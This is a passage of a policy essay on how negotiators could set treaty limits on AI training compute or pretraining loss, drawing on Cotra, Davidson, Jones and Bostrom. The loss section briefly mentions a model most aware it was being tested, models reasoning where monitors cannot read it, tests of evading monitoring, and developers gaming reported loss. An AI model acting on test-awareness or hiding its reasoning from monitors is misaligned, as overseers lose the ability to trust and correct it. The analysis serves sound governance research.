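*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and objects to treating any one measure as settled. It recommends that policymakers first state what they want to achieve, then choose a measure that suits it, such as FLOP or the number of users. They should also be ready to replace the measure as well as update the threshold. This advice concerns duties such as disclosure and outside assessment, but it applies even more strongly to a cap.

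### Limiting pretraining loss instead

One possible replacement is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, so a lower loss means better prediction.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of what AI systems can do comes from getting better at prediction, which loss measures, and that developers should adopt loss as a shared measure. He proposes "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68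 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, but doesn't know what they will be.

Loss has an advantage over FLOP because it falls when a better algorithm or dataset lets a developer train a stronger model with the same compute. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, mainly because it takes no account of reinforcement learning. He supported the point with data on both companies' models. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports these data in detail in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The scores below come from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index.

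| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

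A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have failed seriously as a safety limit, because it would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, whose capability score is 12 points higher. Over longer periods, loss and capability scores move together, though not at a steady rate. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, but capability scores have not sped up nearly as much.

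The two companies' losses are not comparable, because each company measures its own models on its own data. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, adds that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fix this fairly easily with a shared test set.

Kaplan's next objection, which is harder to fix, is that a developer can make its loss look worse with almost no drawback, for instance by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining or by training partly on some other objective. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so they wouldn't notice a worse product. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has an infinite loss on ordinary text but may still be extremely capable. They think auditors would catch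 anything so crude, but that it could be unclear whether some subtler changes counted as cheating. A developer trying to get around a compute cap, by contrast, has to hide chips or running time.

The remaining drawback is how laboratories would respond to the limit. Kaplan expects them to apply heavier reinforcement learning to smaller pretrained models, which he thinks is more dangerous because it amplifies any flaw in how a task is scored. In Anthropic's automated tests of four models with similar post-training, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. This evidence is thin, and Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested. He also concedes that models with a lower loss can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, where monitors can't read it.

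A related problem, which Lorica (2026) raises in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, is that laboratories can keep finding better ways to train while a limit holds. Larsen and colleagues also worry that these methods would build up unused, and that a company could exploit them all at once if it broke the limit. They still favour the proposal because it would slow development in the meantime and developers could add to it later. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores after post-training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research.

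### Carrying the rule to another scale

The rule works on any scale that negotiators can agree on, as long as moving along it in one direction always makes danger more likely. On the loss scale that direction is down, so the percentiles run the other way. With a cost ratio of 9, the limit belongs at the 90th percentile of danger-onset loss, which leaves a 10% chance that danger begins before the loss falls that far. Suppose negotiators centred danger-onset loss at 0.69, in the middle of Pachocki's window, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The limit would be 0.728, just below the 0.732 of OpenAI's unreleased November model. With a standard deviation of 0.04, it would be 0.741, and that model would already have crossed it. (Pachocki gives no such distribution, and his window refers to new capabilities in general.)

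Developers get different losses from the same compute, so experts have to estimate the onset of danger separately for compute and for loss. The distribution will be wider on a scale that tracks danger poorly. If every developer got the same loss from the same compute, converting a compute cap into a loss limit would change nothing, because the conversion would preserve percentiles.

Suppose experts' uncertainty would have a standard deviation of 2, in log10 FLOP, if a given amount of compute always produced the same ability. Differences in data and in the mix of training stages add an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.5, which raises the total to √(2² + 1.5²), or 2.5. With a mean of 28 and a cost ratio of 9, the cap then falls from 25.44 to 24.80, which is less than a quarter as many FLOP, and the expected loss at the best cap rises by a quarter. A measure that tracked ability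 more closely than FLOP does would let negotiators permit more training at the same risk.

This calculation assumes that the extra error is as likely to raise the onset as to lower it. But a treaty binds many developers, and danger begins with the developer that gets the most from its compute, so variation among them also lowers the centre of the distribution. Gaming lowers it too, because a developer that inflates its reported loss gets a more capable model under the same limit. Negotiators who expect gaming have to estimate the onset as developers would report it once the limit is in force, and records from before the limit are a poor guide to that.

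Negotiators can also set limits on two scales and prohibit any model that exceeds either one. If each limit alone has a 10% chance of being too loose, the chance that a dangerous model passes both is at most 10% and probably lower, so they could relax each limit somewhat without accepting more risk. The gain is largest when the two measures fail for different reasons, as compute and a capability score taken after post-training might.

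## Estimating how much compute it takes to reach danger

Once a treaty has named its danger and said which operations count, the critical-fractile rule needs a probability distribution for danger-onset compute. The best-known published estimates describe something slightly different, namely the compute needed to train AI that could transform the economy or do nearly all intellectual work. They also assume the algorithms of 2020, so negotiators have to convert them before using them. Other evidence comes from the training runs that companies have already carried out, apparently without catastrophe. (The conversions and caps in this section are worked here.)

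### Estimates anchored in biology

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" model with 2020 methods. Such a model would, roughly, lift the growth of the world economy from about 3% a year to about 30%. No one had built anything like it, so she used the human brain as a yardstick. She guessed that the model would perform about 10¹⁶ operations for each second of thought, ten times her central estimate for the brain, and would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The cost of training is then a product of three terms:

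training FLOP = (FLOP per second of experience) × (seconds of experience per example) × (number of examples)

The number of examples grows with the number of parameters. If the model needs about ten examples per parameter and each lasts one second, training takes 10¹⁶ examples × 1 second × 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 3 × 10³¹ FLOP.

The middle term, which Cotra calls the horizon length, is roughly how much experience the model needs before it gets feedback on how well it did. Feedback comes within a moment when the task is predicting the next word, but might take months when it is running a research project. Cotra thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, and called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median estimate ranges from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on the horizon.

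She also considered three anchors that don't start from present-day neural networks, and gave each hypothesis a probability.

| Hypothesis | What it assumes | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | About 1,000 times the compute a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Seconds or minutes of experience per example | 20% |
| Genome | About as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
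| Medium horizon | Hours or days per example | 30% |
| Long horizon | Months or years per example | 15% |
| Evolution | About as much compute as all animal brains performed over evolutionary history, some 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
| None of these | More compute than evolution | 10% |

A brain running at 10¹⁵ operations a second for 10⁹ seconds performs 10²⁴ operations. The lifetime hypothesis starts from this figure and has a median of about 10²⁷ FLOP, fourteen orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

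The cap depends mostly on the hypotheses that require the least compute. The lower half of the short-horizon hypothesis accounts for about 10% of the probability, and the lifetime hypothesis adds a little more. The 10th percentile, where a cost ratio of 9 puts the cap, is therefore at about 10³¹ FLOP or slightly lower. Evidence that short-horizon training is enough would change the cap a great deal, while new evidence about evolution, or about tasks that take years to learn, could move Cotra's median a long way and hardly affect the cap.

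### From brains to automated work

Tom Davidson's takeoff model, published by Open Philanthropy in 2023, estimates how quickly AI would go from being able to do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by their value, to doing all of them. It measures progress in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. For example, one FLOP with 2025 algorithms might achieve as much as ten with 2020 algorithms. Davidson's median estimate for AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks is 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. His best guess is that the 20% level takes four orders of magnitude less, though he considers anything from one to eight plausible.

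*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, turns this gap into a formula. Let T be the effective compute needed for full automation and Δ the gap in orders of magnitude. The share of tasks that AI can do stays at its starting level until effective compute reaches T/10^Δ, then rises by the same amount with each order of magnitude until it reaches 100% at T. If T is 10³⁶ and Δ is 4, each order of magnitude beyond 10³² adds a quarter of the tasks that AI couldn't do at the start. *GATE* also lets developers make up for a smaller training run, within limits, by using more compute to run the AI.

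These three estimates are not independent. Davidson reused Cotra's distribution of training requirements, and *GATE*, which builds on both, treats T as an input that users can change. All three also assume that better algorithms simply divide the compute required by some factor. *GATE* acknowledges that this reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension and leaves out data availability and quality.

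### Bringing an old estimate up to date

To convert Davidson's median to the algorithms of December 2026, we have to allow for about six and a half years of progress. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, the estimate that MIRI cites, it falls by a factor of 3^6.5, or about 1,260, over that period. This reduces 10³⁶ FLOP to about 10³³. If algorithms only double in efficiency each year, as Davidson assumed in 2023, the factor is about 90 and the result is about 10³⁴ FLOP.

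This is still the compute needed for full automation, and the first serious danger should come earlier. A system can help someone make a pathogen without being able to do every cognitive job. An automated AI researcher only has to do the tasks of AI research, which Davidson assumes are somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy. He believes that by the time AI can replace all human cognitive work, it could very likely disempower humanity permanently. For a treaty concerned with loss of control, full automation is therefore close to the latest plausible point at which the danger begins.

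The takeoff model can't be used to estimate how much earlier danger begins. Davidson lists superhuman deception and situational awareness among the milestones that the model cannot predict. As a crude substitute, we can use the point at which AI can do 20% of tasks. Lowering 10³³ FLOP by his best guess of four orders of magnitude gives 10²⁹ FLOP, and his full range gives anything from 10²⁵ to 10³². The illustrative distribution centred at 10²⁸ is one order of magnitude below the 10²⁹ estimate. The high distribution, centred at 10³², suits someone who expects danger to begin only when AI can do almost all tasks.

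The factor of 1,260 may also be too small for very large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little for small runs and much more for large ones. In his made-up example, a new design saves 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If that pattern continues, a factor measured on today's runs understates the saving on a run of 10³³ FLOP, and the converted estimate is too high.

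The published estimates give considerable support to MIRI's position that nobody knows how much training compute is dangerous. Cotra's median moves by seven orders of magnitude depending on the horizon length, which is uncertain, and the gap between partial and full automation can move the converted figure by another seven. A wide distribution can express this uncertainty, but one can object that its width is also a guess. Negotiators who accept that objection need a method that doesn't rely on a single distribution.

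### What current models used

The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 model, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 26.7 on the log10 scale. Someone who extrapolated the roughly fivefold yearly growth in training compute might have expected every leading model of late 2026 to use well over 10²⁶ FLOP in training.

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train its Claude models. Most of those released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and some took considerably less. He attributed much of the recent gain in ability to better algorithms, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expects progress may speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. Since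 June, Anthropic has recommended that regulation of large developers' models start at 10²⁵ FLOP, down from the 10²⁶ FLOP it called a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, SB 53.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that McCandlish's figure includes reinforcement learning, and calls it really bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, smaller and less visible groups of chips can train them. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. He considered the case in which Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods have since made training about three times as efficient, so that an equally capable model would now take about 10²⁶. This is an outsider's guesswork, though it fits what McCandlish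 said.

We can use these figures to check the older forecasts. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP with today's algorithms is equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Davidson's best guess is that AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks needs 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms, so current models should be about three orders of magnitude short of it. Yet McCandlish describes AI as already starting to take on research into algorithms. This may be partly because AI research is easier to automate than other work, but it also suggests that the 2020 estimates were too high or that algorithms have improved faster than threefold a year. Either explanation would put danger-onset compute for today's algorithms below 10²⁹ FLOP, the figure we get by converting Davidson's estimate.

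### Learning from runs that went safely

If danger had begun at 10²⁴ FLOP, someone would presumably have noticed by now. Experience with large training runs should therefore remove some probability from the bottom of the distribution. In the simplest version, negotiators are certain that every run up to some level s was safe. They delete all the probability below s and scale up the rest so that it adds to 100%. For any c above s, the new probability that danger begins at or below c is

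F_new(c) = [F(c) − F(s)] / [1 − F(s)]

In this example, s = 26.7, the compute of Grok 4, and the central distribution has a mean of 28. That distribution has 25.8% of its probability below s and 74.2% above it. The 10th percentile of the part above s is the point with 25.8% + 7.4% = 33.2% of the original probability below it. That point is at z = −0.43, so the cap for R = 9 is 27.13.

| Cost ratio R | Cap before the update (log10 FLOP) | Cap after the update (log10 FLOP) | Cap after the update in FLOP |
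|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26.65 | 27.72 | 5.2 × 10²⁷ |
| 9 | 25.44 | 27.13 | 1.4 × 10²⁷ |
| 99 | 23.35 | 26.75 | 5.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 999 | 21.82 | 26.70 | 5.1 × 10²⁶ |

The cap has risen almost fiftyfold for R = 9 and by nearly five orders of magnitude for R = 999, where it is now just above Grok 4. A higher R would lower the cap toward 26.7 but never below it, because every percentile of the new distribution is above 26.7. On these assumptions, a cap under the current frontier would give up benefits without preventing any harm. Anyone who wants such a cap, as MIRI does, has to reject either the certainty or the way the calculation treats old training runs.

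A good reason to reject the latter is that a safe run is evidence only about the algorithms that produced it. Grok 4 dates from 2025, and the same 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would train a stronger model today. The 2026 Claude models are better evidence about current methods, and most of them were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. If negotiators delete the probability below 26 instead of 26.7, the cap for R = 9 is 26.6, or about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is less than a third of the cap in the table and slightly below what Grok 4 used.

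Cotra made a gentler cut in 2020. The largest run she considered was AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the computer game StarCraft II, at about 10²³ FLOP. She set the probability to zero below that level, left it unchanged above 10²⁷, and reduced it on a sliding scale in between. This removed about 30% of the probability under the lifetime hypothesis and 10% under the short-horizon one. With threefold yearly progress, 10²³ FLOP in 2020 corresponds to about 10²⁰ today, so anyone who updates her distribution has to base a new cut on recent runs.

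Her argument was that AlphaStar cost around a million dollars to train, and if a transformative model had been possible for a little more than that, some company would have built one and made a fortune. The argument is weaker for danger, because companies look hard for abilities they can sell but have much less reason to look for signs that their products have become dangerous.

### If existing models may not be safe

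Suppose that danger began somewhere below s, and let ε be the chance that the world would nevertheless look as it does now, with no obvious catastrophe. A model might have a dangerous ability that no one has yet drawn out, for instance, or a misuse might take years to come to light. Under Bayes' rule, each possible onset below s keeps a share ε of its original probability instead of losing all of it. The chance that danger has already begun is then

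ε × F(s) / [1 − F(s) + ε × F(s)]

Setting ε to zero gives the clean cut used in the previous table, while setting it to 100% leaves the original distribution unchanged, because the lack of a catastrophe then provides no information. The next table gives the cap on the log10 scale for values of ε in between, again using the central distribution and s = 26.7.

| Chance that danger would have gone unnoticed (ε) | Cap for R = 9 | Cap for R = 99 |
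|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.13 | 26.75 |
| 10% | 27.00 | 25.15 |
| 20% | 26.87 | 24.49 |
| 50% | 26.12 | 23.78 |
| 100% | 25.44 | 23.35 |

A modest chance of unnoticed danger has little effect on the cap when R is 9. When R is 99, a 10% chance lowers the cap by a factor of about forty, to below the compute that trained GPT-4. That reduction undoes almost half of the 3.4 orders of magnitude by which the update had raised the cap at this R.

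Setting the chance that danger has already begun equal to the critical fractile gives the amount of doubt at which the cap drops below the frontier:

ε = [1 − F(s)] / [R × F(s)]

For the central distribution, this is about 2.9/R, or 32% for R = 9, 2.9% for R = 99 and 0.3% for R = 999. The worse a negotiator thinks overshooting would be, the more certain they must be about existing models before accepting those models as a floor for the cap.

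How much doubt is reasonable depends on the danger. A machine that openly seized power would be hard to miss, so ε for that event is close to zero. But a treaty that names the automated AI researcher is meant to take effect before anything so visible happens. METR remained unsure how to read even Anthropic's confidential evidence. Kaplan argues against letting AI improve itself without human oversight because of uncertainty about alignment, meaning whether AI systems have the goals their developers intend. According to IT之家, McCandlish says that relying only on a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. When people who have seen the evidence are this uncertain, an ε below 3% for the automated researcher is hard to defend.

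The table is probably too pessimistic in applying the same ε to every level of compute below the frontier, because people have had years to find out what models of 10²⁴ FLOP can do but only months with the newest ones. If ε is smaller at lower levels of compute, the remaining probability is concentrated just under the frontier. For R = 99, the cap would then be higher than the table shows, though it could still be below the training compute of existing models. Cotra's sliding scale has this shape, and a treaty body could ask experts to draw one for each danger on its list.

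### Combining experts who disagree

A treaty body will hear from people whose probability distributions for danger-onset compute barely overlap. Suppose one group centres its distribution at 26 and another at 32, both with a standard deviation of 2, and the body trusts the two groups equally. It can combine their distributions in two obvious ways.

It can average the two groups' probabilities that danger begins below each level of compute. The 10th percentile of the averaged distribution is the level at which the two probabilities add up to 20%. The second group's probability is close to zero at the low end, so this level is nearly the same as the first group's 20th percentile, which is 24.32.

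The body can also average the two groups' percentiles. The first group's 10th percentile is 23.44 and the second's is 29.44, so the average is 26.44, which gives a cap of 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is more than a hundred times the cap of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the other method gives from the same evidence and cost ratio.

| Cost ratio R | Cap from averaging probabilities (log10 FLOP) | Cap from averaging percentiles (log10 FLOP) |
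|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.00 | 29.00 |
| 3 | 25.99 | 27.65 |
| 9 | 24.32 | 26.44 |
| 99 | 21.89 | 24.35 |

The methods agree at the median but give increasingly different results as R rises. Averaging probabilities counts the groups' disagreement as extra uncertainty, producing a distribution with two humps and a standard deviation of 3.6. Averaging percentiles doesn't add this uncertainty. It produces a single hump centred at 29, with the same standard deviation of 2 that each group had alone.

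For setting a cap, averaging probabilities is better. If the body gives each group a 50% chance of being right, the expected loss from any cap is the average of the losses that the two groups expect. The cap that minimises this average is the critical fractile of the averaged probabilities. With R = 9 and one order of magnitude of undershoot as the unit of loss, the expected loss is 5.8 at a cap of 24.32 and 7.7 at 26.44, which is a third higher. At the higher cap, the first group puts the chance that danger has already begun at 59%, and the second puts it near zero. The average is 29%, nearly three times the 10% that the body meant to accept.

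Averaging percentiles makes more sense when experts reason from the same evidence and differ only because each reads it a little too high or too low. Their errors then partly cancel, and the truth probably lies between them. Groups whose centres are six orders of magnitude apart more likely have different theories of what makes AI dangerous, and if one theory is right, the onset is probably near that group's centre, not at the midpoint. Cotra treated her hypotheses this way, averaging their probabilities using the weights she had given them.

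Averaging probabilities gives a low estimate a lot of influence. If the second group moved its centre from 32 to 40, the cap for R = 9 would not change noticeably, whereas averaging percentiles would raise it by four orders of magnitude. The weight on the low estimate therefore needs more justification than the exact position of the high one. If the body hears from one group centred at 26 and three centred at 32, and weights all four equally, the cap rises from 24.32 to about 25.5, or 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is reasonable if the three reached their view separately. But if all three took their distribution from Cotra, they should together get the weight of one group, and counting them separately makes the cap about fifteen times too high.

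Safe experience should also change the weight given to each group. The group centred at 10^26 FLOP gave a 64% chance that danger would begin below 10^26.7 FLOP, and the group centred at 10^32 gave only 0.4%. If negotiators are certain that all runs up to 10^26.7 FLOP were safe, the first group's weight falls from 50% to 27% because it made the worse prediction. Cotra made the same adjustment when she reduced the weight of the hypotheses that had given most probability to low levels of compute. With the new weights, the cap for R = 9 is 10^27.45 FLOP. If the body cut off each group's distribution but kept the weights equal, the cap would be 10^27.10 FLOP, less than half as high.

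## Estimating the costs of a cap that is too low or too high

Once negotiators have a probability distribution, they still need the cost ratio R = b/a, where b is the marginal cost of overshooting and a that of undershooting. Arguments about AI policy are usually about totals, such as the cost of a catastrophe or the value of everything AI could bring, and using totals gives the wrong cap. (The cost ratios and caps in this section are worked here from illustrative inputs, and the caps use the central distribution.)

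The cost of overshooting depends on how much it raises the chance of a catastrophe, not just on how much a catastrophe would cost. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, and raising the cap by one order of magnitude would bring $5 trillion in benefits if it were safe. If overshooting by an order of magnitude adds two percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, its marginal cost is 2% of $1,000 trillion, or $20 trillion. Dividing that by $5 trillion gives R = 4, which puts the cap at the 20th percentile, or about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Using the full $1,000 trillion would instead give R = 200 and a cap of about 7 × 10²² FLOP, which is three thousand times lower.

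In general,

R = (p × V) / (B × Y)

If the cap is too low, the loss per order of magnitude is a = B × Y, where B is the yearly benefit from one more order of magnitude of training compute and Y is the number of years the cap stays in place. If the cap is too high, the expected loss per order of magnitude is b = p × V, where p is the chance of catastrophe that each order of magnitude of overshoot adds and V is the value that a catastrophe would destroy.

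### What a low cap gives up

We can estimate B by comparing a world that caps training at 10²⁶ FLOP with one that caps it at 10²⁷, assuming that danger begins above both. People in both worlds keep their existing models, run as many copies as they like and continue to improve their algorithms. B is only the extra value of what the larger models can do, so it is much smaller than AI's whole contribution to the economy.

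Economists could estimate the cost of a cap that is too low by running a model such as *GATE* with two different ceilings on training compute and comparing consumption in each case. *GATE* estimates how many tasks effective compute can automate and how much economic output results. It includes several constraints on growth, such as energy limits and the cost of building data centres quickly, so the next tenfold increase in training compute could add little to consumption for some years. It leaves out productivity growth unrelated to AI and the creation of new kinds of work.

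In the worked case, B is $1 trillion a year, about 1% of world output, and Y is five years. The number of years matters because a temporary cap postpones benefits instead of destroying them. A treaty body that expects to raise the cap sooner should use a smaller Y.

### What a high cap allows

The probability p is conditional on danger having already begun, because the distribution of danger-onset compute covers the chance that it hasn't. Most published estimates of AI risk are not conditional in this way. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Those answers presumably allow for the possibility that nobody builds a dangerous system. A negotiator who uses one of them for p counts that possibility twice and gets an R that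 is too low.

A constant b describes the harm badly if most of it arrives as soon as developers pass the onset.

V can be estimated from the value US government agencies place on a life when they write safety rules, which Jones, an economist at Stanford, reports is about $10 million. At that rate, a V of $1,000 trillion corresponds to 100 million deaths, which might be the toll of an engineered pandemic. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, V is $80,000 trillion and b is $1,600 trillion. R then rises from 4 to 320, and the cap falls to about the 0.3rd percentile, or 3 × 10²² FLOP. That is close to the compute at which GPT-3 models began to do arithmetic.

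Nobody has to pay the $80,000 trillion, which is several hundred times what the world produces in a year. The $10 million figure comes from what people give up to avoid small risks, and here it only converts lives and money into the same unit. The conversion works as long as the benefit lost to the cap is small compared with people's incomes.

A bigger problem is that the figure is American. Jones values a typical American's remaining life at about 180 years of average consumption, at $56,000 a year. If average consumption worldwide were $10,000, the same multiple would give $1.8 million a life, an R of 58 and a cap of 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The lower figure reflects how much a dollar matters to a poorer person, and it suits a benefit that the whole world shares. If most of the $1 trillion a year went to rich countries, the higher figure would be more accurate.

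Either a or b can change depending on who bears each loss, how many developers evade the cap, how much enforcement costs, and how much safety research the cap prevents.

### Growth against survival

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, studies when economic growth is worth a risk of extinction. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by a fraction g for each year that people use it, and each year of use carries a probability δ of killing everyone. People should continue for another year as long as

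δ × v ≤ g

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For the United States he puts a year of life at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000, so v is about 6. With growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, the expected loss is 6% of a year's consumption and the gain is 10%, so people should use the AI. With a risk of 2%, the loss is 12% and they should never start. Jones made up both risks, and doubling one reverses the decision.

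As people get richer, v rises, because another dollar adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, with a 1% yearly risk of extinction, it is best to run the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold and means accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. At γ = 2, it is best to stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the accumulated risk is 4%.

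We can build R from the same parts. Suppose one more order of magnitude of compute would raise consumption by 10%, while overshooting by one would add a 2% chance of extinction. If the cap is permanent, both losses last for the whole future, so its length cancels and R is (2% × 6) / 10%, or 1.2. If the cap delays the gain by only five years, R is much higher. With a discount rate of 2%, the whole future is worth about 50 years at today's level, and

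R = (2% × 6 × 50) / (10% × 5) = 12

The cap is about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the permanent case and 1.4 × 10²⁵ in the temporary one. Negotiators can set a much lower cap if they are confident that the treaty will let them raise it later.

In a fuller model, Jones has people decide once whether to adopt AI, and calculates the highest one-off extinction risk worth taking. He compares 10% annual growth with an immediate jump to infinite consumption, and also considers the case where AI halves the death rate.

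| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because the benefit of consumption is bounded. Halving the death rate would justify a much larger risk. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are measured in the same units, so that bound doesn't apply to gains in lifespan. Wealth alone is therefore a fairly weak reason to raise a cap, and most of the case for a low R has to rest on medical advances.

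Jones's model leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024) examined pauses in *'The AI Dilemma'*, a summary and extension of Jones's paper. In August 2025, Houlden reported that an error in the code had made it settle on solutions that were only locally optimal, and that with the error corrected, a pause is optimal in some cases.

### Lives that delay fails to save

If negotiators value each life lost in a catastrophe at $10 million, they have to value each life lost to delay at the same amount. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day. He thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, and he compares building one to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

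Those deaths come to about 62 million a year, or $620 trillion at $10 million each. The next table keeps p at 2% and V at $80,000 trillion, but a now also includes the value of the deaths that one more order of magnitude of compute would have prevented over five years.

| Share of deaths prevented | a | R | Cap in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 trillion | 320 | 3 × 10²² |
| 1% | $36 trillion | 44 | 9 × 10²³ |
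| 10% | $315 trillion | 5.1 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| All | $3,108 trillion | 0.5 | 7 × 10²⁸ |

In the last row, setting the cap too low is the worse error, so the cap should be above the median. For a five-year cap, even 1% may be too high. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments must pass clinical trials and reach large numbers of people. Models below the cap could also do some of the same research. But $10 million may be too little for someone whom a cure would restore to youth, and Bostrom's argument depends on such cures.

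His simplest calculation assumes that people now have 40 years left to live on average, and that with superintelligence they would have 1,400, which is what they would get if their risk of dying stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching at once raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that everyone dies. The answer is any x below about 97%. This choice is between launching now and never launching, which is a very different choice from setting a temporary cap. When Bostrom lets people wait for safety research, the best delay is often a few years, and for many settings he favours moving quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

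The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that most people don't value their lives this way. He expects that few would accept even a 1% chance of being killed in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom allows for some of this reluctance. He notes that few people would bet their lives on a coin toss that could double their remaining years, and he adds a degree of risk aversion taken from health economics, which lengthens the best delay without changing the overall picture. If Haggstrom is right about what people would accept, that adjustment is much too small. Haggstrom also thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's people. A cost ratio can't express this requirement, because the requirement applies however large the expected gain is.

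In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader asked why the paper gave so little space to ordinary medical research as another way to extend lives. Bostrom agreed that medical progress would lengthen the best delay, but said it had been slow so far. Another reader pointed out that AI could do worse than kill everyone, for instance by letting a few powerful people keep everyone else in servitude forever. If such outcomes are likely enough to matter, V is larger than the value of everyone's lives.

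People also differ in how much they have to lose. Bostrom expects old, sick or poor people to prefer an earlier launch, and Jones finds that people with low consumption should be more willing to gamble for higher living standards. A treaty body that gave extra weight to the worst off would probably choose a lower R than one that weighted everyone equally.

### Discounting

Discounting means giving less weight to benefits and harms the further off they are. Most of what people give up under a temporary cap comes within a few years, while extinction destroys the distant future as well. A lower discount rate therefore raises b more than a. In the example with a 10% gain delayed for five years, cutting the rate from 2% to 1% raises the value of the future from 50 years to 100 and doubles R from 12 to 24.

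The effect is similar in Bostrom's timing model, although there the decision is when to launch. Let m₀ be today's yearly death rate (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), r the rate at which safety research reduces the risk, and ρ the discount rate. Rearranging his equations shows that it is best to launch when the chance of catastrophe has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r + ρ)

If the risk starts at 50% and safety research removes 5% of what remains each year, someone who doesn't discount should wait about nine years and launch at a risk of 32%. Someone who discounts at 3% should wait about fifteen years and launch at 23%. A higher rate favours waiting in this model because it reduces the value of the centuries of life that a successful launch would bring. But it lowers R for a temporary cap, where people mostly give up near-term benefits. Bostrom adds that discounting can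 favour an earlier launch if life afterwards would be much better as well as longer.

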